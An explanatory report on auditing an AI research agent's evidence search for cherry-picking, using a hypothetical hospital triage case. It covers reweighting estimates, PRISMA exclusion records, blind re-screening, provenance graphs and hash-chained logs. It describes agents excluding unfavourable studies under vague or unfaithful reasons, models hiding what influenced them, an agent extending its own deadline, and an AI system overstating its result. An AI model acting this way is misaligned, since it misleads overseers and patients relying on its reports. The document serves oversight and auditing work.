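| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the documents the agent read, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% with the public agent. With the public agent, the predictions alone reduced the error by 58%, so most of the gain came from having a reasonable guess about every document in the pool, and little came from the logged probabilities. On the medical questions, the predictions alone did worse than the plain average, so the improvement came from combining them with the logged probabilities.

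Simpler methods sometimes do better than CESS. In a further test with searches of up to ten rounds, CESS had an average error of 0.310, compared with 0.243 for a method that pulls the average of the documents read towards the typical answer for other questions. CESS also put the evidence on the wrong side, or wrongly called it neutral, in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the plain average. In another comparison, the researchers tuned a simple shrinkage method until it was as insensitive to order as CESS. The simple method had the lower error in ten of 28 settings and CESS in three, with no detectable difference in the rest.

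These results are averages over many questions, but a safety case concerns only one. Xiao and colleagues did not test how reliable the estimate is for a single report. The hospital could use CESS as a warning that the triage agent's reading was probably lopsided, but it shouldn't replace reading the documents the agent skipped.

### Correcting an estimate and measuring the effect of a search

CESS estimates what the pool supports, not how much the search method skewed what the agent read. Suppose the triage agent searches the same 60 relevant documents twice, with supporting studies ranked first in one run and opposing studies first in the other. The documents it reads average +0.8 in the first run and −0.4 in the second. The pool's average is +0.2, so a perfect correction would change both figures to +0.2. The difference between them would then be zero, although the ranking had shifted the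 average of what the agent read by 1.2 points. Xiao and colleagues prove that if a method always recovers the pool average, subtracting one of its corrected estimates from another can't reveal the effect of the search.

Measuring that effect requires changing the search and running it again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 searches on the medical questions. In half, the agent chose the documents, and in the other half, software chose them at random. Within each half, the agent decided when to stop some searches, and the rest ran for ten rounds. The measured effect of the agent's choices correlated only weakly with the difference between CESS estimates (0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other).

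The effect of document choice was fairly consistent when the researchers repeated the searches, with a repeatability score of about 0.68 out of 1. The effect of stopping was much less consistent, at about 0.10. One pair of runs would mostly show noise, so a hospital would need many pairs to tell whether the triage agent's decision to stop had favoured the tool.

### Documents the agent could not have chosen

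CESS requires two conditions that an ordinary search often fails to meet. The first is a known pool of documents. The live web has no list of all its documents, so the hospital's librarian would have to assemble a collection of triage studies and have the agent search that. CESS would then correct for one-sided reading within the collection, but the corrected estimate would still favour the tool if the collection did.

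The second condition is that every document must have had some chance of selection. A fixed top-ten cut-off breaks it, because any document below tenth place has a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for a document that the agent could never have opened. Xiao and colleagues then replace the single estimate with an interval. If a share ρ of the pool is unreachable (a different ρ from the one in the stopping rule) and the reachable documents average θ₊, the pool average must lie between

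(1 − ρ) × θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ) × θ₊ + ρ.

The lower end of the interval assumes that every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper end assumes that they all score +1. If 40% of the pool is unreachable and the reachable documents average 0.5, the reachable documents contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the interval runs from 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The reachable evidence clearly favours the claim, but the full pool might lean slightly against it.

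The interval can be too wide to use even when it contains the right answer. In one simulation, only 3.6% of documents were reachable on average. The intervals contained the right answer all 16,000 times, but at that level of access an interval covers about 96% of the scale.

The alternative is to build some randomness into the search. Suppose that each time the agent opens a document, software has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it at random from the whole pool. Each of the N documents in the pool then has a probability of at least 0.1/N of being opened at each step, so no document counts for more than ten times its normal weight. The agent would waste some effort on irrelevant material, but the hospital would get an estimate that the ranking doesn't entirely determine.

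### Which commercial agents could log the probabilities

The hosted search tools from OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to supply the probabilities that CESS needs. OpenAI's technical reference lists probabilities for the words in a model's messages, but none for its choice of which page to open. Anthropic's example of a search result contains no probability either. A company using these tools can log addresses, page openings and limits, which is enough for many of the checks on stopping but not for the correction.

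A commercial agent could supply the probabilities if the company ran the search tool. According to OpenAI's guide to deep research, developers can connect their own search servers through MCP, a standard way of linking models to outside tools. The server would have to draw each document at random with known probabilities and return only that document. Xiao and colleagues did much the same with Open Deep Research, replacing its search tool but leaving its planning, query writing and report writing unchanged. If the server returned a list and let the model choose, the probability of each choice would again be hidden inside the model.

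The company could try to estimate those hidden probabilities by restarting the agent from the same point 100 times and counting how often it opened each document next. In a simulation, Xiao and colleagues found that probabilities estimated from visible features of the ranking worked about as well as exact ones. But a document that the agent never opened in 100 attempts could have a true probability of zero or of nearly 3%, and CESS treats those cases very differently. An unfavourable study on the second page of results is likely to be one of these unopened documents.

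## Recording exclusions and the reasons for them

The triage agent read 120 documents and then left them out of its report. It never read some others, because a software cut-off removed them or their titles looked unpromising. All of these are exclusions, and systematic reviewers have a standard way to account for them.

### The PRISMA flow diagram

PRISMA 2020, the main reporting guideline for systematic reviews, includes a flow diagram that traces records from the initial search to the studies in the finished review. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, authors should report how many records they found, how many they removed before screening (duplicates, for example) and how many they rejected by title or abstract. They should also report how many full documents they could not obtain, how many they rejected after reading, with the main reasons, and how many they included.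 If software rejected some of the records, they should count those separately from the ones that people rejected.

*Hyperbaric Oxygen Therapy and Female Infertility*, a review of pressurised-oxygen treatment, shows why the separate counts matter. Its authors found 76 records, removed 15 duplicates and two ineligible records, and rejected 44 of the remaining 59 by title and abstract. Of the 15 reports left, they could not download four, and they read the other 11 and excluded nine, five of which were animal studies. Only two studies remained, so the four unread reports could easily have changed the conclusion. If they had been counted as ordinary exclusions, readers would not know that nobody had read them.

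An agent's flow needs an extra line for results that software discards before the model sees even a title. Suppose every triage query returned at least 20 results, so that the company's limit of 20 per query let 800 through to the model, and that these contained 500 distinct documents:

| Step | Number | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Results of 40 queries | 2,400 | |
| Duplicates removed | 900 | Deduplication software |
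| Distinct documents | 1,500 | |
| Cut off before reaching the model | 1,000 | The 20-result limit |
| Title and snippet seen, document not opened | 350 | The model |
| Opened and read | 150 | |
| Excluded after reading | 120 | The model |
| Used in the report | 30 | |

If the company reported that its agent had "screened 1,500 documents and excluded 1,350 by title", it would be wrong about 1,000 of them, because nobody judged whether those documents were relevant.

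PRISMA 2020 has a box for "records marked as ineligible by automation tools", but putting the 1,000 there would be misleading because a limit on position isn't an assessment of eligibility. In *8. Selection Process*, the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, says authors should state whether software excluded records on its own or only double-checked people's decisions, and give any threshold the software used.

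### Lists of excluded studies

Readers can't tell from the totals whether a particular exclusion was fair. PRISMA 2020 therefore also calls for a list of the studies that might appear to qualify but didn't, with a reason for each and a citation so that readers can look up the study. It also recommends listing potentially relevant studies whose full text the reviewers could not get, and pointing out any exclusion that readers might dispute. One of its examples, a review of drug-coated balloons for stents that have narrowed again, names seven excluded studies and explains why each didn't qualify, such as a trial in arteries without stents.

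Human teams usually list only the near misses, because writing a reason for every rejected record would take too long. An agent that excludes 120 records can quickly write an entry for each. The safety case should still contain a short list of near misses, since few people will read all 120 entries.

### Privilege logs

Lawyers face a harder version of this problem, because they sometimes have to account for documents they are entitled to keep secret. In US federal lawsuits, a party can withhold a relevant document if it is privileged, as confidential legal advice usually is. Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the party to describe the document well enough to "enable other parties to assess the claim", without revealing the protected content. Parties usually do this in a privilege log, a table that lists each document's date, author, recipients, general subject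 and type of privilege. If the other side doubts an entry, it can ask the judge to read the document in private.

The triage company could use the same format for evidence that it can't show to everyone. An entry might read "Company evaluation, June 2025, 4,100 patients at two hospitals, reports missed cases, excluded because data collection was unfinished." The hospital would then know that a large study of the exact question exists, and could ask for someone independent to read it.

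In litigation, a privilege log lists only the relevant documents that a party withheld as privileged. The other side normally gets no list of the documents that the party judged irrelevant, and no reasons for excluding them. An agent can exclude an unfavourable study just by calling it irrelevant, so a log of this kind can't replace a full list of exclusions. Some parties also log documents by category instead of one by one, which saves work, but a broad category can cover documents that have little in common.

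### What an exclusion entry should contain

Here is an invented entry for one of the 120 documents that the triage agent read and excluded:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | 97, "Under-triage after a software rollout", hospital audit, 2024. Saved copy attached |
| Found by | Query 18, position 2 |
| Stage | Excluded after reading |
| Text the agent received | Pages 1 to 20 of 34 |
| Reason | No comparison with nurses |
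| Matching rule in the protocol | None |
| Passage relied on | Page 4: "We reviewed all patients whom the software assessed between March and August." |
| Other rules failed | None |
| Decided by | The agent, model version of 10 February 2026. No person checked the decision |
| Confidence | 0.9, as stated by the model |
| Earlier decisions | Accepted at step 212, excluded at step 268 |

The passage lets a reviewer see what the agent based its decision on, but it can't prove that the audit contains no comparison. The agent received only the first 20 pages, so it would have missed a table of nurses' results on page 31. When a source is excluded because something is missing from it, the entry should state how much of the text the agent received.

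The agent accepted the audit and dropped it 56 steps later, so the reviewer should also read the log of those steps. The agent may have reread the audit and noticed a problem, or the company may have sent a new instruction. If the software had overwritten the earlier decision, the reviewer would not know that the agent had first accepted the audit.

A stated confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean the decision has a 90% chance of being right. The hospital can test these figures by checking whether about nine in ten of the exclusions marked 0.9 were correct. Until then, it could check the low-confidence exclusions first, but it shouldn't skip the others.

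The agent needn't write a reason for each of the 350 documents it saw listed but didn't open. The saved titles, snippets and rankings show what information it had when choosing which to open. If the company asked the model afterwards why it skipped each one, the model would probably produce plausible explanations, but they would not be a record of anything that happened during the search.

### Checkable and uncheckable reasons

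Reason codes are a fixed list of grounds for exclusion, which lets a reviewer count and compare decisions. The codes should match the protocol's inclusion rules, as most of the triage agent's do:

| Reason code | Documents | Based on a rule in the protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns neither the tool nor triage nurses | 41 | Yes |
| No evidence on missed serious cases | 32 | Yes |
| Not a study, audit or incident report | 18 | Yes |
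| Dates from before 2018 | 6 | Yes |
| No comparison with nurses | 9 | No |
| Low quality | 14 | No |

A reviewer can check "no comparison with nurses" by opening the document. The reason may be true and the exclusion still wrong, because the protocol accepts evidence on cases missed by the tool or by nurses and doesn't require evidence on both. A reviewer can't check "low quality", because it doesn't identify a defect or a standard. The agent could have written "did not follow patients after they left the emergency department", which a reviewer could confirm or refute.

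The last two codes account for 23 exclusions. Some of those documents may fail another rule, so the hospital has to check them. Suppose it finds that 15 meet every rule in the protocol, and that 12 of the 15 count against the tool. Restoring those 15 would change the report's evidence from 27 documents for the claim and three against to 30 for and 15 against. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average would fall from +0.8 to (30 − 15)/45, or about +0.33.

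A vague category hides this kind of selection because reviewers cannot check whether the agent applied the same standard to the documents it kept. Suppose that seven of the 14 "low quality" documents are unfavourable hospital audits that no journal has reviewed, and that the agent used six favourable reports that had not been peer-reviewed either. If the agent had given "not peer-reviewed" as its reason, reviewers could see the double standard by checking the sources it used. Because it gave "low quality" instead, the company can say that the seven audits had some other weakness.

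Published reviews also contain vague reasons for exclusion. *Mental health status and related factors influencing healthcare workers*, a review of studies from the COVID-19 pandemic, excluded 59 of the 220 articles read, 42 of them "due to inconsistent results". The article's wording could mean that those 42 measured something other than what the review needed, or that their findings disagreed with the rest, in which case excluding them would be cherry-picking. The article refers readers to a supplementary table for details.

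PRISMA 2020 warns against another common phrase, "no relevant outcome data", because a study may not have measured the outcome, or may have measured it without reporting the result. For the triage tool, a trial that never counted missed cases has no data on them, but if a manufacturer counted them and left the figure out, the hospital should ask for it.

Many documents fail more than one rule, but PRISMA 2020 requires only the main reason for exclusion, so an agent could report whichever reason looks least suspicious. The agent should list every rule that a document fails, or at least apply the rules in an order fixed by the protocol and record the first failure.

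### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Even a specific, accurate reason may not be what led the agent to exclude a document. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often models reveal what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

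Planted hints are artificial, and the problem appears to be rarer without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. These models are now old and were not screening documents, so the figures are not estimates for the triage agent.

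Zhang and Li's 2026 proof about single runs also applies to exclusions. Two agents can record the same reason for rejecting the same audit, even though one would have rejected it whatever its results and the other would have kept it if the results had been favourable.

The hospital can test for this by making a copy of document 97 with the same methods but favourable results, then giving the agent each version 20 times from the same point in the search. Suppose the agent excludes the real audit in 18 runs and the favourable copy in five, each time because there is "no comparison with nurses". Neither version has a comparison, so that reason can't explain the difference, and the results must have affected the decision. The test shows how the agent tends to behave, but it can't prove why the agent excluded the audit in the original run.

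This test takes too much work to repeat for all 120 documents. For most of them, the reviewer should treat the stated reason as a claim about the document, then check whether it is true and whether the protocol allows exclusion for that reason. The reviewer can make both checks without knowing what happened inside the model.

### Blind second screening

The usual way to check exclusions is to have a second person screen the documents. That person can screen everything independently, or check only a sample or only the exclusions. PRISMA 2020 notes that a single screener is more likely to miss relevant studies. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, which the EQUATOR Network cites, single reviewers screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies.

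For the triage search, the second screener should have the protocol and the documents but not the agent's decisions or reasons. A screener who has already read a reason such as "no comparison with nurses" will tend to look for confirmation of it. The hospital should shuffle the 120 excluded documents with the 30 that the agent used, because a screener given only the excluded documents would know that the agent had rejected all of them. At ten minutes each, the 150 documents would take 25 hours, which is reasonable for a safety case.

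As far as possible, the screener should also not know which conclusion each document favors. Someone could black out the figures for missed cases but leave enough text to show that the document reports them. When the screener and the agent disagree, another person decides without knowing who made which decision.

A second AI model would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both receive the company's prompt. If the hospital uses one, it should write the prompt itself and have a person check some of the cases where the models agree. Reading all 1,350 documents that the agent never opened would take 225 hours at the same pace, so a random sample makes more sense.

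### How accurately AI screens documents

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's aiR for Review, a generative AI tool for e-discovery. They compared the tool's decisions with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter.

The tool's recall was 89% and its precision 85%. Single human reviewers had similar recall in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Results also varied by type of document, and the tool was less consistent at labelling which legal issue a document concerned. When the tool and human reviewers disagreed, comparing their decisions can't show which was right. The test involved an e-discovery vendor, so independent replication would be useful.

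In the diabetes review, re-screening 100 of Claude Sonnet 5's exclusions found two mistakes. That 2% is an error rate among exclusions, not recall, which is the share of relevant studies the model kept. It suggests about seven mistakes in all 339 exclusions, though a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. Losing seven relevant studies would matter much more if the model had kept only ten than if it had kept several hundred. The triage agent's error rate has the same limitation. If 15 of its 120 exclusions are wrong, 87.5% are right, but the agent would have excluded a third of the eligible documents it read (15 of 45).

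Published rates of wrong exclusion for generative AI range from 1% to 83%, with a median of 28%, which is too much variation to give the hospital a reliable figure. The hospital needs an error rate for this agent on this question, and it should calculate the rate separately for favourable and unfavourable documents. If the agent wrongly excludes 5% of the favourable documents and 40% of the unfavourable ones, the overall rate would not show the bias.

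### PRISMA-trAIce and the objection to it

PRISMA 2020 predates today's AI agents and includes only brief instructions on automation. Holst and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed a checklist called PRISMA-trAIce to fill the gap. They adapted it from existing guidelines for reporting on AI in medicine. Several of its items bear directly on exclusions:

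- separate counts of the documents that AI and people excluded at each stage
- the full prompts, and settings such as temperature
- the form of the AI's output, and any processing before people saw it
- how many people checked the output, whether they worked independently, and what share they checked
- how the team measured the AI's errors, and what it found.

The adapted flow diagram also separates software that performs routine tasks, such as removing duplicates, from AI that judges documents. This distinction would help with the triage search, though the 20-result limit doesn't fit either category well. The checklist has no item for the passage each decision was based on or for reversed decisions, so a team could complete it without giving reviewers a way to check individual exclusions.

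The PRISMA Executive, which oversees the official guidelines, declined to endorse the checklist. In an August 2026 letter, *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues objected that the checklist's developers had not followed the approval process for extensions or the established guidance on building consensus. They found very little information on how the developers had chosen the items. They also warned that the PRISMA name could confuse authors about which checklists to use.

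Holst and colleagues acknowledged in their article that they had held no formal consensus exercise and had not tested the checklist with users. They argued that a guideline developed over several years could be obsolete on publication, and that unreported use of AI was the greater risk. They planned annual revisions with help from the research community. The checklist's rapid development may explain why the article describes it as having 14 items while the article's own table lists 17.

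The letter is about the process and the name, and it doesn't argue that any particular item is wrong. The Executive agrees that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools and says it will publish its own "soon". In late November 2026, the journal's list of works citing the checklist included the letter and about 40 other articles, but no reply from the developers. The triage company can reasonably borrow items from PRISMA-trAIce, but it shouldn't present them as an official PRISMA standard.

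Two similar names add to the confusion. PRISMA-AI, listed as under development on PRISMA's extensions page, is for reviews of AI treatments and tools, not reviews that use AI to screen studies. Some websites describe a "PRISMA 2026", but in mid-November 2026 the official PRISMA site still gave PRISMA 2020 as the main guideline. PRISMA-C 2026 does exist, but it is an extension for reviews of treatments for children and adolescents.

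### The RAISE guidance

RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis) covers how to choose and test AI tools and report their use. Members of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an international group on automating reviews started it, and more than 30 authors later joined. According to UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, the first version appeared in September 2024, the second in June 2025 and the third on 13 March 2026.

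James Thomas and Kaitlyn Hair presented the revised guidance in April 2026 at the US National Academies webinar *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*. Their slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, set out four expectations. Review authors remain responsible for their work, including the decision to use AI. They must show that AI won't undermine the review's rigour, report its use fully, and keep it under human oversight.

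The guidance distinguishes between verifying an AI's output and validating the AI for the job. A person can verify a model's draft search query by reading it. Screening involves too many decisions to check this way, so the team has to validate the model by testing it on documents from that review. The team should also keep the documents it uses to improve the prompt separate from those it uses to measure accuracy. Otherwise, it may tune the prompt to the test documents and overestimate the model's accuracy.

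For the triage search, people could label 200 documents before the agent starts. The company could use 100 to refine the screening prompt, while the hospital keeps the other 100 to test it. Few documents in a typical search are relevant, so the hospital should check that its half includes enough eligible ones, both favourable and unfavourable. An agent that searches, screens and extracts data needs a separate test for each task, because it may be good at one and poor at another.

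Under RAISE, the team then decides whether to use the tool, use it with safeguards, or not use it, based on the strength of the evidence and the harm that mistakes could cause. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on how accurate a tool must be. The hospital and the company therefore have to set their own threshold, and they should write it into the protocol before they see the test results.

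## Structuring the record and protecting it from later changes

The triage company's log now holds 40 queries, their ranked results, 120 exclusions with reasons and the decision to stop. To rely on this log, the hospital must be able to trace a sentence in the report back to the search behind it, and must know that nobody has since removed an awkward entry.

### Entities, activities and agents

Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from and which steps and actors produced it. The usual starting point for writing it down is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It has three basic types:

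- An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a list of search results or a sentence in a report.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a search.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Named relations connect these types. For example, "used" links a search to its query, "was generated by" links a result list to the search, and "was derived from" links a sentence to a document. The standard can also represent the protocol as a plan (the steps an agent intended to follow) and a result list as a collection with members. A set of provenance statements can itself be an entity, so the record can include who wrote those statements and when.

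PROV-DM predates today's language models and has no types for prompts or model calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added them in *PROV-AGENT*. In their extension, each tool use links to the AI agent responsible and to the model calls that informed it, and each call links to its prompt, response and model settings. They demonstrated it on a workflow that imitates one under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent makes a control decision for each layer, based partly on its earlier decisions, so one error can spread. The links let researchers trace a bad decision back to the prompt and sensor readings behind it, and forward to the later layers it affected.

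### Tracing one claim back to its query

Suppose the triage report contains this sentence: "At one hospital, the tool missed 4% of serious cases and nurses missed 6%." A reviewer could follow it back through the record like this:

| Item in the record | PROV type | Link to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 12 of the report | Entity | was generated by |
| Writing step, with its saved prompt and response | Activity | used |
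| Document 96, saved copy, table on page 7 | Entity | is a member of |
| Results of query 18, document 96 in position 1 | Entity (collection) | was generated by |
| Query 18, general web search, 5 March 2026 | Activity | followed |
| Protocol of 4 March 2026 | Entity (plan) | |

Document 97, the unfavourable hospital audit, ranked one place lower in the same results. The agent excluded it, so no sentence in the report can be traced to it. W3C gives a similar example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting wouldn't normally count as derived from that paint, even though the painter used it during the same activity.

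To find contrary evidence that a cherry-picked search left out, a reviewer has to start from each result list and check whether the agent used each document, excluded it or left it unopened. Tracing back from the agent's conclusions would miss this evidence because it didn't contribute to them. Starting from the result lists works only if the company records each exclusion as an entity, with links to the document, the rule and the screening step. PROV-DM allows such entries but doesn't require them.

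### What current systems capture

In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on recording what AI agents do. They found that most systems cover one part of the job:

- General agent frameworks produce detailed logs of actions but mostly leave the checking to other tools.
- Citation checkers test whether sources support claims, but mostly look only at the final answer and the retrieved text.
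- Security tools follow untrusted data into an agent's actions, often without asking whether the data supports any claim.

No system in the comparison explains how evidence, tools, memory and messages together shaped an agent's answer. One line of work does separate supported claims, unsupported claims and omitted evidence, and reviewers need to see the omitted evidence to detect cherry-picking. None of the systems' descriptions establishes that the logs are protected against later tampering, so whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder them. That is acceptable when developers use their own logs to fix faults, but not when a hospital has to rely on a company's logs.

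The survey isn't exhaustive. It grew from 15 starting works by following citations, and no independent second coder checked its judgements, so other systems may do better.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research proposal

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that agents can now write reports faster than people can check them. Under their Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard, a research agent is auditable if verifying its claims takes far less effort than producing them. The verifier may use only the agent's output, the cited sources and a graph that links claims to evidence. An agent fails the standard if someone has to reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

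The standard has four measures. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources:

PCov = |{c ∈ C : π(c) is complete}| / |C|,

where C is the set of claims and π(c) is the path behind claim c.

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims:

PSnd = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[v(c, s) > τ].

Here P is the set of pairs (c, s) in which claim c cites source s. The score v(c, s) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the source supports the claim, and τ is the threshold for adequate support. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

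Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent detects and reports:

CTran = |D| / |K|,

where K is the set of all such conflicts and D is the set of those it reports.

Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim:

AEff = (1/|C_sample|) × Σ T_c,

where T_c is the time in minutes for claim c, and the sum covers a representative sample of claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in each claim's path as a quick substitute for timing experts.

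They illustrate the measures with the question of whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents. An agent retrieves four sources and makes three claims: that looking things up raises accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and subjects. In the version without visible reasoning, only the first claim has a valid path to its sources, so coverage is 0.33. One citation in four supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The agent reports neither of two contradictions, so transparency is 0. A version that records its reasoning steps scores 1.0 on all three measures.

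This example is an illustration, not a test of real agents, and it doesn't quite fit the definitions. The formula for transparency counts conflicts between two sources, but the example counts conflicts between a source and a claim. The paper's text also gives 0.25 as one claim in four, although there are only three claims. The figure gives it as one citation in four, which matches the formula.

### How a one-sided search can score perfectly

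The first three measures are based on the sources the agent retrieved, so evidence it never retrieved can't lower the score. Suppose the triage agent had retrieved only the 30 documents it used, 27 for the claim and three against. If every sentence has a complete path and every citation is accurate, coverage and soundness are both 1. If each document for the claim conflicts with each document against it, there are 27 × 3 = 81 conflicts. A report that discloses all 81 has a transparency of 81/81, or 1.

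If the agent had retrieved all 60 relevant documents, 36 for and 24 against, and written the same report, there would have been 36 × 24 = 864 conflicts. Disclosing 81 of them would give a transparency of about 0.09, so the agent would score lower despite having searched better.

Contradiction transparency can therefore expose an agent that found contrary evidence and left it out, as long as the record covers everything it retrieved. It can't expose a search that missed the evidence. Measuring audit effort doesn't help either, since a report with less contrary evidence may well be quicker to check. Rasheed and colleagues designed the standard mainly to catch unsupported claims and hidden conflicts, and it could still be useful for that. But the hospital shouldn't treat a perfect score as evidence that the search was balanced.

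### Claim graphs and plain logs

Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs of an agent's actions are not enough, because they don't connect evidence to conclusions. Their main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system that tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. Its method improved accuracy but required more computation, yet the system's paper described the result as an improvement in efficiency. The logs showed what the system had run, but outside evaluators spent hours working out how it had reached that conclusion. A link from the efficiency claim to the measurement behind it could have shown them much sooner that the evidence was about accuracy.

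Plain logs are easy to collect, take few resources, and require less judgement than graphs. Software can record that query 18 returned document 96, but someone has to decide whether document 96 supports sentence 12, and they may be wrong. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a graph saves more checking time than it takes to build, and that software can check it in milliseconds per claim. However, the savings they cite come from agents that use graphs to solve problems or store memories, not from audits of research reports.

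The log is more important for detecting cherry-picking. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can produce the same graph of claims and evidence, so nobody can reconstruct the search from the graph alone. A reviewer who has the full log and the finished report can add the claim links later. The triage company should therefore keep the full log and add links for the sentences that the safety case depends on. Whether these links help auditors find more errors is a separate question.

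### Who should write the record

Wang and colleagues also sort the links in a record by origin, which tells a reviewer how far to trust each one:

| Origin | Source of the link | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | Software around the agent, as the step happens | Query 18 returned document 97 |
| Inferred | A person or model, afterwards | Document 96 supports sentence 12 |
| Declared | The agent's own statement | "I excluded document 97 because it has no comparison with nurses" |

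They rank declared links as the weakest. A summary that the triage agent writes after finishing is the agent's own account, and may leave out searches, merge steps or give the work a tidier order than it had. Even an agent that keeps notes as it works can get simple facts wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an AI research system in which the agent kept its own timeline. In three of five runs, after software condensed the agent's conversation history, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from records kept outside the research agent.

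The code that passes calls between the agent and its tools is better placed than the agent to write the log. Souza and colleagues add a short marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around each model call, which automatically save the inputs and outputs. Only the agent can state its reason for an exclusion, so the software should save that statement when the agent makes it and label it as the agent's own.

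More detailed logging can't establish that a document supports a claim. It also can't establish that the document influenced the report, as Zhang and Li proved for single runs. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on people who judge whether documents support the claims and on the ability to rerun the agent with something changed.

Recording software can lose entries too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which several processes wrote to the same log at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight, 31.32% did. An agent that runs searches in parallel could unintentionally lose records of the evidence it excluded this way. The company can prevent this by sending every entry through a single writer, and it can number the entries so that any gaps are visible.

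### How a hash chain exposes a deleted exclusion

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. If the agent revises a decision about a document, the software adds a new entry and keeps the old one. But an administrator may be able to turn this protection off, so changes to the log must also be detectable.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short value called a hash. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which the first entry starts from the fixed word "GENESIS" and a checking program reports the first mismatch.

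Suppose the triage log had only three entries. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters, since a real SHA-256 hash has 64:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query 18 returned documents 96 and 97 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Excluded document 97: no comparison with nurses | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | Used document 96 for sentence 12 | b90a | 42d7 |

The software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If the company deletes entry 2, entry 3 still gives b90a as the previous hash, but the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e, so the checking program reports a mismatch. If the company instead rewrites the reason in entry 2, that entry's hash is no longer b90a, and the program again reports a mismatch.

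A more careful forger would delete entry 2, change the previous hash in entry 3 to 7c1e and recalculate entry 3's own hash, which might become e35f. This would leave a valid chain of two entries. The hospital can detect the change only if it already knows that the log had three entries and ended with the hash 42d7.

The number of entries matters as well as the final hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the exclusion had been the last entry, the company could delete it and leave a shorter log that still looked valid.

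### Sending the hash to someone outside

The triage company could send the hospital the latest hash and entry count after every ten queries. The hospital could then detect changes to any entry except those added since the last message. The company could also send the hash to a timestamping authority, an organisation that certifies that data existed at a given time.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and checking how often their software detected it. Their "batch hashes" each combine the hashes of 100 events, and for the test they put the outside copy on a public blockchain.

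| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batch hashes | With an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain detected changes to every entry except the final one, because no later entry contained its hash. The last row covers an operator that shows different logs to different people. Each version is valid on its own, so the difference can be found only by comparing it with an outside copy.

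A blockchain is optional. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it worthwhile mainly when the two sides haven't agreed on a neutral third party. The hospital and the company know each other, so they can choose a timestamping authority in advance, which may be simpler and cheaper than using a blockchain.

Hashing adds little overhead. In the same tests, recording a typical event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Some events took around 30 milliseconds because the software was completing a batch. Publishing the batch hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, at the fees the researchers assumed. Most of the events were synthetic, but five sets of real coding-agent logs showed a similar pattern.

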